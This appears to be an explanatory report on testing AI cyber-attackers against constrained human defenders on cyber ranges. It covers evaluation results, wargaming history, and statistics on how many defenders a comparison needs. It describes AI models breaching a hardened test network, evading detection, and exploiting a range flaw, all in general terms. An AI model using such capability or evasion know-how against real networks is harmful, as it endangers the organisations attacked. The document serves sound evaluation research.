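# Bounded free play with human defenders in tests of AI attackers

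## Why tests of AI attackers need a defender, and what kinds there are

Bounded free play is a way of testing how well an AI system can break into computer networks. People defend the network during the attack and choose their own actions, but within limits that the organisers fix beforehand and keep the same for every AI system they compare. It is a compromise between a scripted defence and one where people may do whatever they like.

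### How a test on a cyber range works

The tests take place on a cyber range, an isolated copy of a computer network that testers can attack, damage and restore to its starting state. Earlier tests relied more on capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the attacker exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text, the flag. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, moved on from public puzzles of this kind because they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to link them into a complete attack.

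A run is one attack, from the restored starting state to the end. Before each run, the testers must decide where the attacker starts. They may put it outside the network with no password, or give it control of one machine inside, on the assumption that an employee has already opened a malicious attachment. They also set an objective, such as administrative control of a particular group of machines, and a stopping rule.

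Tests differ in when they stop the attacker, and this affects the scores. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave their AI attacker exactly 60 minutes on one set of networks and no fixed limit on others. AISI instead limits tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The number of tokens roughly tracks how much computation an attack uses. On one of AISI's ranges the limit was 100 million tokens per run, and the best model was still making progress as it approached that limit. Its score therefore depends partly on the limit, and two scores are comparable only if the limits match.

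That range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and no model had finished it before. The share of successful runs is the simplest score, but all models that never finish score zero, however far they get. Counting completed steps gives more detail. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Other testers count captured flags, or machines on which the attacker has gained full control, and most also record time and cost.

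The three successes and seven failures also show how much luck affects a single run, since the network was the same each time and nobody was defending it. A language model chooses its output partly at random, and a small early difference in what it tries can change the rest of the attack. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same range, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, luck would still produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved a second range that the older one had failed to solve, so the improvement is probably real. A human defender adds a second source of variation.

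### What happens when somebody responds

In most large organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) monitors the network for intruders and handles alerts. Suppose an attacker controls one office computer, finds another employee's password in a file there, and uses it to log in to a file server at two in the morning.

Monitoring software on the server checks the login against its rules and raises an alert. The alert shows only that the login matched a rule. The colleague may be working late, and an analyst in a busy SOC sees many alerts with similarly innocent explanations, so the analyst must first decide whether to close this one or investigate. An attacker that moves slowly and imitates ordinary office work may never draw more scrutiny than this.

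If the analyst does look further, they check where the login came from, what else that account has done this week, and whether the office computer has run any unfamiliar programs. They are trying to list every machine and account that the attacker holds. This takes time, and the attacker keeps moving while they work.

Containment means cutting the attacker off by disconnecting the office computer, disabling the stolen account and blocking the outside address that the attacker's software reports to. The hard part is deciding when to do it. A SOC that acts on an incomplete list of what the attacker is using leaves a way back in and reveals that somebody is watching. If it waits for the full list, the attacker may reach the objective first. Some actions also hurt the organisation, since disconnecting the file server stops everyone who works from it. The SOC cleans and restores the machines afterwards,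 but by then it has usually either stopped the attack or failed to.

A defender forces the attacker to avoid detection, keep a spare way in, notice when it has lost access and make a new plan. On The Last Ones, a model had no reason to do any of this. AISI acknowledged that the range had no active defenders and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. A reckless attack that reached the goal therefore scored as well as a careful one.

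### The Zero Energy result

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, closes part of this gap. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find on earlier ranges, but planted none here, in order to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path on its own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection, which is software on the machines that automatically blocks or reports activity it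 detects as malicious.

Each model started on a machine with standard attack tools and a connection to the network, but had no login for the network. Its objective was to obtain the stored password hash of the research domain's chief administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use in place of the real one. The model was given no guidance beyond this objective.

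OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two successful models found routes through the range that its builders had not built into it.

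AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. A mistake in the range's router also let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on simulated hardware, and the machines lacked recent security updates. AISI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, and thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it.

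The most important caveat for this report is that nobody was defending the range. It had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, and no person or AI system investigated any alerts the models set off or acted to contain the attacks. The test therefore can't show whether an analyst would have noticed the faked connections.

The missing SOC also makes the models' times hard to interpret. The slower model's median of 42.6 hours is more than five eight-hour shifts, and the faster model's 15.4 hours is about two. On an undefended range, the extra 27 hours only cost more money. Against a SOC, they might decide the outcome by giving analysts more time to find the intruder. They might also make no difference, if analysts would detect both models in the first hour or never detect either. Both models have a 100% success rate, so a test with a defender is one of the few ways left to find out which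 is more dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that attacking and avoiding detection are separate skills that need not improve together. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short tasks that simulate network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On evasion tasks, they scored 52% and 51%. The two models were thus nearly level at evasion, although in Zero Energy one succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. The tasks were short and isolated, and 52% is not the chance of evading a SOC, which may get dozens of opportunities to notice something during a long intrusion. But the scores are reason to doubt that a ranking from an unmonitored network would hold on a monitored one.

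Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide more direct evidence by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without a defender. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, their best defence cut the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. The defenders were AI agents, though, and they tightened the machines' security as well as responding to the attack, so part of the effect comes from the tighter security.

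AISI had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the most capable models, and it planned future ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that AI agents solved puzzles that had defeated most human participants, taking under an hour on each. This led the researchers to conclude, like AISI, that tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also warned that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

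### Scripted defence and free play

One way to address the second warning is to remove the defender's skill from the test by using a scripted defender, a defence whose response to each event the testers fix before the run. For example, a rule might disable an account ten minutes after the monitoring software reports a login to it from an unfamiliar machine. Runs will still differ, because the attacker will trigger different rules on different days, but the same event gets the same response in every run, whichever AI system is attacking. If one attacker then does better than another, the cause is either the attacker or chance, and the testers can reduce the role of chance by adding runs. Extra runs are cheap because a script can work through the night and at weekends.

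A script contains only what its author thought of. On Zero Energy the models invented techniques as they went along, and nobody could have written a rule for each of them in advance. Broad rules help, because the rule about unfamiliar logins will catch any new technique that ends in an unfamiliar login. But the script cannot reason about the attacker. It will not connect two faint hints unless somebody wrote a rule for that pair, and it will not notice that an intruder keeps returning to one server and probably wants something on it. A capable attacker could even exploit the rules. If an alert always takes a machine offline, the attacker can set off alerts on the machines that the defence relies on, and the script will take them all offline, whereas a human analyst would probably become suspicious by the second one.

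Free play, at the other end, lets the defenders take any action that the network allows. People can watch for an hour before acting, guess what the intruder is after, plant a false password for the intruder to find, and change their minds when the guess turns out wrong. This is much closer to what an attacker would meet in a well-run organisation, and it tests abilities that an empty network does not.

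However, free play makes it hard to compare AI attackers. Suppose one AI system fails against a team on Monday and another succeeds against a different team on Tuesday. The second system may be the better attacker, or Tuesday's team may have been slower or gambled on watching the wrong server. Using the same team on both days doesn't solve the problem, because by Tuesday the team knows the network and has seen an AI attack on it. With a scripted defender, testers could repeat the comparison until luck averaged out, but repeating it with people takes many hours of staff time. For every seat in the SOC, twelve runs of 15.4 hours require about 185 hours of watching, and eleven runs of 42.6 hours require about 469.

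None of the tests described here put an AI attacker against human defenders, so the results cannot show how useful a person's freedom to react is, or how much noise it adds. Bounded free play assumes that organisers can at least partly reduce the noise while keeping the benefit. By restricting when defenders act, what tools and permissions they have and which events they face, organisers would remove much of the variation between runs but still let defenders reason. The question is whether people working within such limits can be consistent enough to compare one AI attacker with another, and still free enough to respond to the one they face.

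## What counts as bounded free play

Every test with human defenders has some limits, even in free play, because shifts end and the network allows only certain actions. A run counts as bounded free play if it meets four conditions: a person chooses among real alternatives, the organisers write the limits down before play, the limits are the same for every attacker compared, and the limits do not change according to who is winning.

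### What goes wrong without each condition

An analyst who must disconnect a machine whenever a red alert appears is carrying out a scripted defence, adding delay and possible error but no judgement. To make a real choice, the analyst needs at least two possible actions that would affect the attacker differently, and enough information to have a reason for preferring one of them.

If the defenders have real choices but the organisers have written no rules, the organisers might tell them three hours into a run not to disconnect the file server, because that would end the attack too early. Nobody can repeat this run, since the ban depended on the organisers' judgement at that moment. The defenders may have spent those three hours preparing to disconnect the server. Organisers who know which AI system is attacking could also favour it without meaning to.

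The limits on defenders have to be the same for every attacker being compared, though defenders can act differently within them. If only one of two attackers faces defenders who can disable accounts, a difference in their scores may come from the defence. Equal limits can still affect attackers unequally. If analysts could watch for 16 hours per run, they would cover the whole of a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but well under half of a typical attack by the slower GPT-6 Astra. That is acceptable, because the difference comes from the attackers' own speed.

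The condition about winning is needed because a rule written in advance and applied equally to everyone can still depend on the score. For example, organisers might give the defenders extra tools whenever the attacker has captured half the flags. Strong attackers would then face a stronger defence than weak ones, and the gap between their scores would shrink. It would be fine to let defenders take a server offline once they have documented two signs of intrusion on it, because this depends on what they have found out about the attacker rather than on the referee's private knowledge of the score.

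### Rigid and free Kriegsspiel

Military wargamers have argued for about two centuries over how much of a game to decide by rules and how much by human judgement. Their evidence comes from games among people, but tests of AI attackers raise a similar problem.

The Prussian army adopted Georg Leopold von Reisswitz's wargame, or Kriegsspiel, in 1812. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes how two teams of officers sat in separate rooms and sent written orders to an umpire each turn. In 1824 Reisswitz's son added dice and tables that converted each throw into a combat result based on the number and type of troops, the firing distance and the terrain.

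Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, calls games in this style "rigid" and says their cumbersome rules made them unpopular with officers until the 1870s. The rules could also give absurd results. Schuurman retells an example from the Prussian officer Klemens Meckel, who complained about the tables in 1873. Three platoons attack two well-protected platoons across open ground and lose a third of their men on the way. Because the two sides are now equal in number, the tables give the attackers a good chance of winning. Meckel thought real attackers would have lost heart long before then. Some players also learned to exploit the rules to win, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

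Meckel wanted the umpire to adjust the odds after each round of fighting. Julius von Verdy du Vernois, another Prussian officer, went further in 1876 and abolished the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. In this "free" Kriegsspiel the umpire decided the result of each battle from experience and was supposed to justify the decisions in a discussion afterwards. The game became faster and more popular, but its results depended on who the umpire was.

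Players chose their own orders in both the rigid and the free war game. Verdy's game was "free" because it gave the umpire more discretion. Bounded free play needs free players and a constrained umpire, so it is closer to the rigid game. This is easier to arrange on a cyber range than it was in 1824, because the network settles most outcomes. If a defender disables an account, the attacker's next login with it fails without an umpire consulting a table. The umpire still has to rule on whatever the range does not simulate, such as whether the fictional company's managers would agree to shut down a server.

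### Experimental wargames and two kinds of validity

Modern researchers who want to test hypotheses with wargames have the same worry about umpires. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, point out that most wargames rely on umpires' rulings, so researchers cannot precisely recreate the conditions of an earlier game. An article in Lawfare adds that designers who make the rulings could steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants.

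In the wargaming literature described here, SIGNAL, a game built by Letchford and colleagues, comes closest to bounded free play. In each game, three players each run a fictional country, with little involvement from referees. Every economic, military or diplomatic action has a defined cost and effect, but players may make any deal the technical rules allow. Thousands of people have played. The researchers wanted to know whether certain new types of nuclear weapon make nuclear use more likely, so they randomly assigned players to different starting conditions and compared what they did. SIGNAL differs from a test of AI attackers in that its researchers are studying the players, whereas the test uses human players to study the attackers.

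*Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) treats control as a matter of degree. A designer can give up some control for more realism, trading internal validity for external validity. Internal validity is how well a study supports its conclusion about cause and effect. In a test of AI attackers, it is high if a difference in results must have come from the attackers and not from the defenders, the network or luck. External validity is how far the conclusion holds outside the study, for instance against another company's SOC.

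The International Crisis Wargame shows how tightly researchers can control a wargame. Groups of four to six players act as the cabinet of a country called Our State, which has lost one of its regions to a neighbour. The researchers randomly vary whether Our State's nuclear command system is vulnerable to cyberattack, and whether Our State can launch a cyberattack on the neighbour's. A facilitator reads from a script and may not add any information. The players agree on a response, then do the same for a more severe version of the crisis. The researchers have run the game more than a hundred times, with over five hundred players.

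To achieve this, Schechter and colleagues left out the opponent. Nobody reacts to the players' plan, and their choices in the milder crisis don't affect the severe one. They accept that the design suits a narrow question about immediate responses better than a question about how a conflict escalates. A network intrusion is a long series of moves and countermoves, so a test that copied this design would lose most of what a defender is meant to add.

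Schechter and colleagues side with experimenters who put internal validity first, rather than with the many wargamers who put realism first, arguing that without internal validity there is no clear finding to generalise. This seems right for comparing AI attackers. If testers can't tell whether one system did better because it faced slower defenders, it doesn't help that those defenders were realistic. But a test that secured internal validity by removing every real choice would only show how attackers fare against a script. Three of the four conditions mainly protect internal validity, and the requirement for real alternatives protects external validity.

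### Borderline cases

Many SOCs work from a playbook, a written procedure for each type of incident. Suppose the organisers require one that dictates every step except whether to disconnect the infected machine at once or keep watching it. This still counts as bounded free play, because the decision changes what the attacker can do next and a sensible analyst could make it differently against different attackers. If the only open decision were which manager to email, and the email had no effect on the attack, the run would be scripted. Because the playbook in the first example dictates nearly all of the defence, the testers should say which decision they left open and should not claim that the attacker beat a human team in general.

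A harder case is a team that may use every tool on the network but has only ten minutes to respond to an alert. If tracing a suspicious login takes twenty minutes, the team can't use that option and may be left with disconnecting the machine or doing nothing. Organisers therefore have to judge which options are available under all the limits together. They could check this in a pilot by showing several teams different attacks. If every team disconnects the same machine every time, the time limit has probably left them no real choice. If teams respond differently and can give reasons that refer to the attack in front of them, they have a real choice despite the time pressure.

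A referee may also veto moves during a run. A veto is harmless if it enforces a limit that everyone knew, such as a ban on actions that would damage the computers hosting the range. But a referee who forbids a move because it seems unrealistic or too effective is inventing a limit during play. Reisswitz's umpires had this power even in the rigid game, and organisers may want to keep it because no list of rules will foresee everything. When an unforeseen veto is unavoidable, the organisers should leave that run out of the comparison, add the rule to the list, and repeat any earlier runs that it would have affected. Repeating runs quickly gets expensive, which is a good reason to do the pilot first.

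### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over limits on free play concerns a US military exercise in which the referees did much more than veto a few moves. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the country had conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation that obtains declassified documents. The exercise was meant to assess a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations, which relied on better information and coordination to win quickly.

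The US side was Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red, which played the forces of a rogue general in a fictional Gulf state in a scenario set in 2007. Red's role was like that of human defenders in a test of AI attackers, because its people were supposed to test the other side by thinking for themselves.

Van Riper (2002) gave a first-hand account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon kept secret until 2024. Red knew that Blue could intercept its radio and telephone traffic, so it sent its most sensitive messages by courier and directed aircraft with flashing lights. Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, the fourth day of the exercise. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what Red did, so he struck first. Red used unconventional means, including attacks launched from commercial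 ships, and defeated the simulated US battle group in ten minutes.

The referees then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who assessed the simulated missile hits had found much heavier losses. According to Van Riper, the referees had worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on.

More restrictions followed. The original rules had already barred Red from starting any significant attack at night, because Blue lacked the staff for round-the-clock operations. The referees rewrote these rules on 28 July and again on the 29th, when they specified that Blue could start combat on land at night but Red could not. That day, the exercise director also began sending orders for Red's forces to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Referees arranged for Red's air-defence batteries to switch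 on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. In August, when Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the referees had Red surrender two of them. They scripted the location of Red's commander each day from 5 August until Blue killed him, as planned, on the 9th.

Van Riper thought the changes to the night rules would have only a minimal effect on the assessment, but that the scripting after 29 July would have a very significant one. He argued that from then on Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win, so its success provided little evidence about the concept, and the event was useful only as training.

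The organisers replied at a Pentagon briefing in September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, said that no exercise can be unconstrained and regretted using the phrase "free play". The live forces' transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so if Red had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, the troops could not have waited for it to clear as they would in a war. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand.

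Kernan also blamed the loss of the fleet partly on the simulation. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, although the navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at commercial traffic. These are serious objections to treating the ten-minute defeat as a forecast, and Van Riper's report addresses them only partly. After discovering that the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the naval assessor removed every hit by those missiles, and the losses fell by just one ship. This correction does not show what would have happened if the fleet had been further from the coast.

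Despite these faults, the period of free play showed the organisers a problem that a scripted enemy waiting for Blue to attack would not have exposed. Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's concept development, said at the same briefing that Blue's staff had failed to see the attack coming, although the new intelligence process was supposed to warn them. He counted this as a failure of the process.

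The argument over chemical weapons shows why it matters to write limits down. Van Riper had made them a central part of Red's strategy. When he asked to use them on 29 July, the exercise director refused because their use did not fit the Red commander's character. When Red asked again on 1 August, the referees said that Blue's response would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had. In September Kernan gave the aircraft timetable as the reason. Each explanation may have been sincere. Van Riper maintained that the character description he had received clearly allowed chemical weapons, and Cash disagreed. One line in the rules could have settled the question before anyone made plans that depended on it.

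Kernan was right that limits alone do not discredit a test. If the organisers had told Red about the 36-hour window and the ban on chemical weapons at the start, both would have been ordinary bounds, and Red could have looked for other ways to win. But so many restrictions came after Red's success and kept Blue in the game. Whether the organisers wanted to keep to the timetable or to see Blue win, Blue's later results no longer depended only on how well it fought. The command came close to conceding this in its own report. The encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* quotes the report as saying that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

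*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) calls a wargame healthy if it meets its objectives. Two of Millennium Challenge's objectives conflicted. It was meant to land real troops on schedule, but also to test a concept against an enemy, Red, who was free to stop them. Once Red threatened the landing, the organisers had to give up one of these objectives.

Testers on a cyber range have less excuse for this. Kernan said he would rather try out concepts in simulation, where you can stop, reset and run the whole thing again, and a range allows the same. If the defenders throw an AI attacker off the network in ten minutes, the testers can record a loss and restore the range for another run. They may still be tempted to let the attacker back in if the defenders are booked and paid for the whole day. The organisers should decide beforehand what happens when a run ends early, and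 schedule enough spare runs to fill the time.

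## Repeatability when the defender is a person

Testers can reset a cyber range between runs but not its human defenders, so anyone comparing two AI attackers has to work out how much of the difference in their scores comes from the defenders.

### Two SOCs under similar attack

A recent US case illustrates how much two SOCs can differ. In August 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (advisory AA26-237A), about two organisations that had asked its staff to attack them. Both attackers and defenders were people. According to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026), CISA attacked both organisations at the same time with comparable techniques.

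Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that three employees at one organisation, in the water sector, clicked a malicious link, and the SOC quarantined their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the other, a government organisation, the attackers took over four workstations and then the domain, the centrally managed group of machines and accounts that makes up most of a company network. Nobody detected the intrusion, and the attackers read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

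Paganini attributes the difference entirely to detection and response. That may be right, but detection and response depend on more than the staff. The government organisation had several SOCs with different monitoring tools, and none could see what the others saw. Analysts received thousands of false alerts, many rated more serious than the alerts from the real intrusion, and had no written procedure for escalating a doubtful case. The phishing emails came from a trusted internal address. The networks also had different weaknesses, a badly configured certificate service in one and a password stored as plain text in the other. If the two teams had swapped places, the gap might have shrunk or reversed.

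A cyber range removes much of this problem because every defender can have the same network, tools and background alerts, but the defenders themselves still differ. Results also vary within a single SOC, as the slowest of the water organisation's three response times was ten times the fastest.

The choice of score also matters. Both organisations lost their domains, so a score that recorded only that outcome would rate their SOCs as equal. But the water SOC had shut the attackers out before CISA switched to what it calls an "assume breach" model, in which insiders gave the attackers a machine to work from. The attackers took the domain from there, although the SOC later caught them again and isolated another machine. Letting them back in made sense for CISA, which wanted to find as many weaknesses as it could, but it means the final result doesn't show how far the attackers would have got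 without help.

### Three kinds of variation

Suppose testers score each run by the number of hours the attacker takes to reach its objective, so that a longer time means a weaker attacker or a better defence. A simple model splits the result of defender *j* against attacker *a* into four parts:

result = average for attacker *a* + skill of defender *j* + fit between *j* and *a* + chance

The testers want to know the attacker's average. The other three parts are noise, and the standard deviation of each measures its typical size.

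D is the standard deviation of defenders' skill. If D is 3 hours, roughly two thirds of defenders will delay a typical attacker by an amount within 3 hours of the average.

I is the standard deviation of fit, or interaction, and reflects how some defenders do unusually well or badly against one particular attacker. An analyst who has spent years studying stolen passwords may quickly catch an AI system that relies on them but struggle against one that breaks in through web applications. Another analyst who is just as good overall may show the opposite pattern.

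E is the standard deviation of the chance variation between runs in which the same defender faces the same attacker. Some of this variation comes from the defender, who may happen to open the important alert first or last, and much of it comes from the AI system.

Studies of AI agents working without an opponent suggest that the AI's share of E is large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a set of software-repair tasks. A model's score on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Some variation remained at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

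Those scores average over many tasks, which reduces the effect of luck. An attack on a range is one long task, and results on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. Scores in that test varied most on complex tasks, where an agent makes more decisions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar problem across four other tasks. In 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

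Testers can separate I from E only by having the same defender face the same attacker more than once. With one run per pairing, a surprisingly good result could come from how well that defender matches up against that attacker, or from chance. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a drug suits some patients better than others. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that repeating the comparison within each patient lets researchers distinguish these differences between patients from other variation.

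Whether I counts as noise depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know which of two AI systems is the greater threat to its own SOC should include the effect of its analysts' particular strengths in the result. A government institute that wants to rank AI systems in general must treat that effect as noise, because analysts in other SOCs will have different strengths. The calculations below assume that the goal is a general ranking.

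### How many defenders a comparison needs

Suppose each attacker gets J runs, each with a different defender. In the simplest design, separate groups of people face the two attackers. Averaging J independent results divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by J, so the average for each attacker has variance (D² + I² + E²)/J. The variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other, so the estimated difference between the attackers has variance

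(2/J)(D² + I² + E²).

In a crossover design, each of J defenders faces both attackers, half of them in one order and half in the other. The testers subtract one result from the other for each defender, then average these differences. A defender who holds up every attacker for three extra hours adds three hours to both results, so their skill cancels out. The variance falls to

(2/J)(I² + E²).

The fit between a defender and an attacker does not cancel, because by definition it differs between the two attackers.

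In an invented example, D is 3 hours, I is 1.5 hours, E is 2 hours, and one attacker is truly 2 hours faster than the other. If testers ran each attacker once, each time with a new defender, the noise would usually be larger than this difference. Even two tests of the same attacker would differ by more than 4 hours on average.

Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. For this, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of the variances above. Of the 2.8, 1.96 comes from the threshold for the test and 0.84 from the wish to pass it four times in five. Rearranging gives the number of runs per attacker:

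J = 2 × 2.8² × (sum of the squared noise terms) / (true difference)².

With separate groups, the sum is 9 + 2.25 + 4 = 15.25 and J is about 60. In a crossover, the sum is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 and J is about 25. A scripted defender does not vary in skill or fit, so the sum is 4.

| Defence | Noise that remains | Runs per attacker | Defenders in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of people | D, I and E | about 60 | about 120 |
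| Crossover | I and E | about 25 | about 25 |
| Scripted defender | E | about 16 | none |

An exact calculation would add one or two people to each human design. The crossover needs fewer people for two reasons, and *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes both for medical trials. Using everyone twice cuts the number of people from 120 to 60, and removing differences in skill cuts it to 25. If each defender is a team of four, the crossover needs 100 people.

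Extra runs per pairing can replace some of the defenders. If every defender faces each attacker twice, the chance term E² halves and the test needs about 17 defenders instead of 25. However, it takes 68 runs instead of 50, and defenders have already seen the attacker when they start the second run. Even unlimited repetition would still require about 9 defenders, because repeating a pairing does not average out the fit between defender and attacker.

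The invented value for E is probably too low for a long attack. Even without a defender, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy was about 10 hours shorter than its median. If E were 5 hours in the example, a crossover would need about 107 defenders, and separate groups would need about 286. But the medians of the two successful models on Zero Energy were 27 hours apart, and a handful of defenders could reveal a gap that large if it persisted with a SOC defending. Tests with human defenders are therefore much better at separating attackers of clearly different strength than at ranking close rivals. Ranking close rivals takes many runs even without human defenders. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling similar AI coding agents apart on one model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

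The limits in bounded free play are meant to shrink D, I and E, but they may also shrink the true difference. Testers can also correct for some of the difference in defenders' skill by scoring them on events that they all face.

### What real experiments have managed

Few experiments have put people against an automated attacker, and those that exist are small by this standard. For *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) recruited 83 software and IT workers online to play a simple game against an AI attacker, and 80 finished. The attacker was a small program that learned by trial and error, very different from the language models AISI tests. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one of six points on a map of a cloud network to protect, and the attacker chose one to target. Half the defenders also saw forecasts based on the attacker's behaviour.

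The researchers were comparing two versions of the game with a single attacker, but the arithmetic for separate groups is the same. They calculated that with 40 people per group, the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.63 standard deviations. In the last ten rounds, the group with forecasts was ahead by 0.23 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. By the formula above, detecting a real difference of that size would take nearly 300 people per group. Workers also chose which version to sign up for, so the groups may have differed from the start. The formula assumes random assignment, and adding more people would not correct any such bias.

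Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, came much closer to a real intrusion. Their range had 37 virtual machines and simulated office workers. Lore, an automated tool that combines machine learning with fixed rules, attacked it for two hours at a time. Defenders could shut a machine down or disconnect it from the network, but they received a penalty for doing so because it disrupted the organisation's work. Five people experienced in reading security logs had a lower total penalty than any of the automated defenders, partly because they handled false alarms better.

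Five defenders may be enough to show that people beat a crude rule that reacts to every alert, but they would be too few to compare two similar attackers. In the invented example, a crossover with five defenders could reliably detect only differences of well over 4 hours. Military experimenters have long worked with similar numbers. Drawing on four years as an analyst at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, McCue (2003) wrote in *The Practice of Military Experimentation* that five repetitions are hard to achieve in most experiments with opposing forces. Planners who hear that an event will be repeated also tend to think of variations for the later runs, which defeats the purpose of repeating it.

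### Learning and fatigue

The formulas treat a defender's skill as constant, but people improve with practice and get worse when they are tired. McCue thought it almost certain that participants would learn from one repetition to the next. Bringing in new people each time avoids this but is seldom possible, and the new group may differ from the old one. Testers therefore have to accept either differences in skill between groups or learning by people who repeat the test, and those who use a crossover design accept the learning.

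If every defender faces attacker A first and attacker B second, B meets more experienced defenders. McCue suggests testing new equipment first and old equipment second, so that if the new equipment still does better, practice can't be the reason. Testers of AI attackers could similarly put the system they expect to be stronger second, when the defenders have had more practice. But they couldn't measure how much stronger it is using a fixed order, and the second attacker could win because the defenders were exhausted by then.

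It is better to balance the order, so that half the defenders face attacker A first and half face attacker B first. Suppose A takes 10 hours against a fresh defender and B takes 8, and that a defender who has already done one run delays the next attacker by an extra hour. Defenders who face A first will record 10 hours for A and 9 for B, a gap of 1 hour. Defenders who face B first will record 8 hours for B and 11 for A, a gap of 3 hours. The average gap is 2 hours, the same as against fresh defenders. Fatigue between runs cancels in the same way, provided it affects both orders equally.

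Fatigue within a run is harder to deal with. An attacker that takes 15 hours will outlast any single analyst, while one that takes 5 may finish before the analyst gets tired. Changing the order of the attackers does not help, because the slow one faces tired analysts whether it goes first or second. If analysts work in shifts, the slow attacker benefits instead from the information lost at handovers. Real SOCs have the same problem, so testers may reasonably count this as part of the slow attacker's strength. They should still use the same shift pattern for every attacker and record when handovers happen.

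Defenders' motivation can change too. McCue warns that if organisers restart an experiment after the opposing force wins early, that force may conclude that it will have to repeat the event until it loses, and stop trying. Defenders on a range could conclude the same, so organisers should tell them beforehand that an early win will count.

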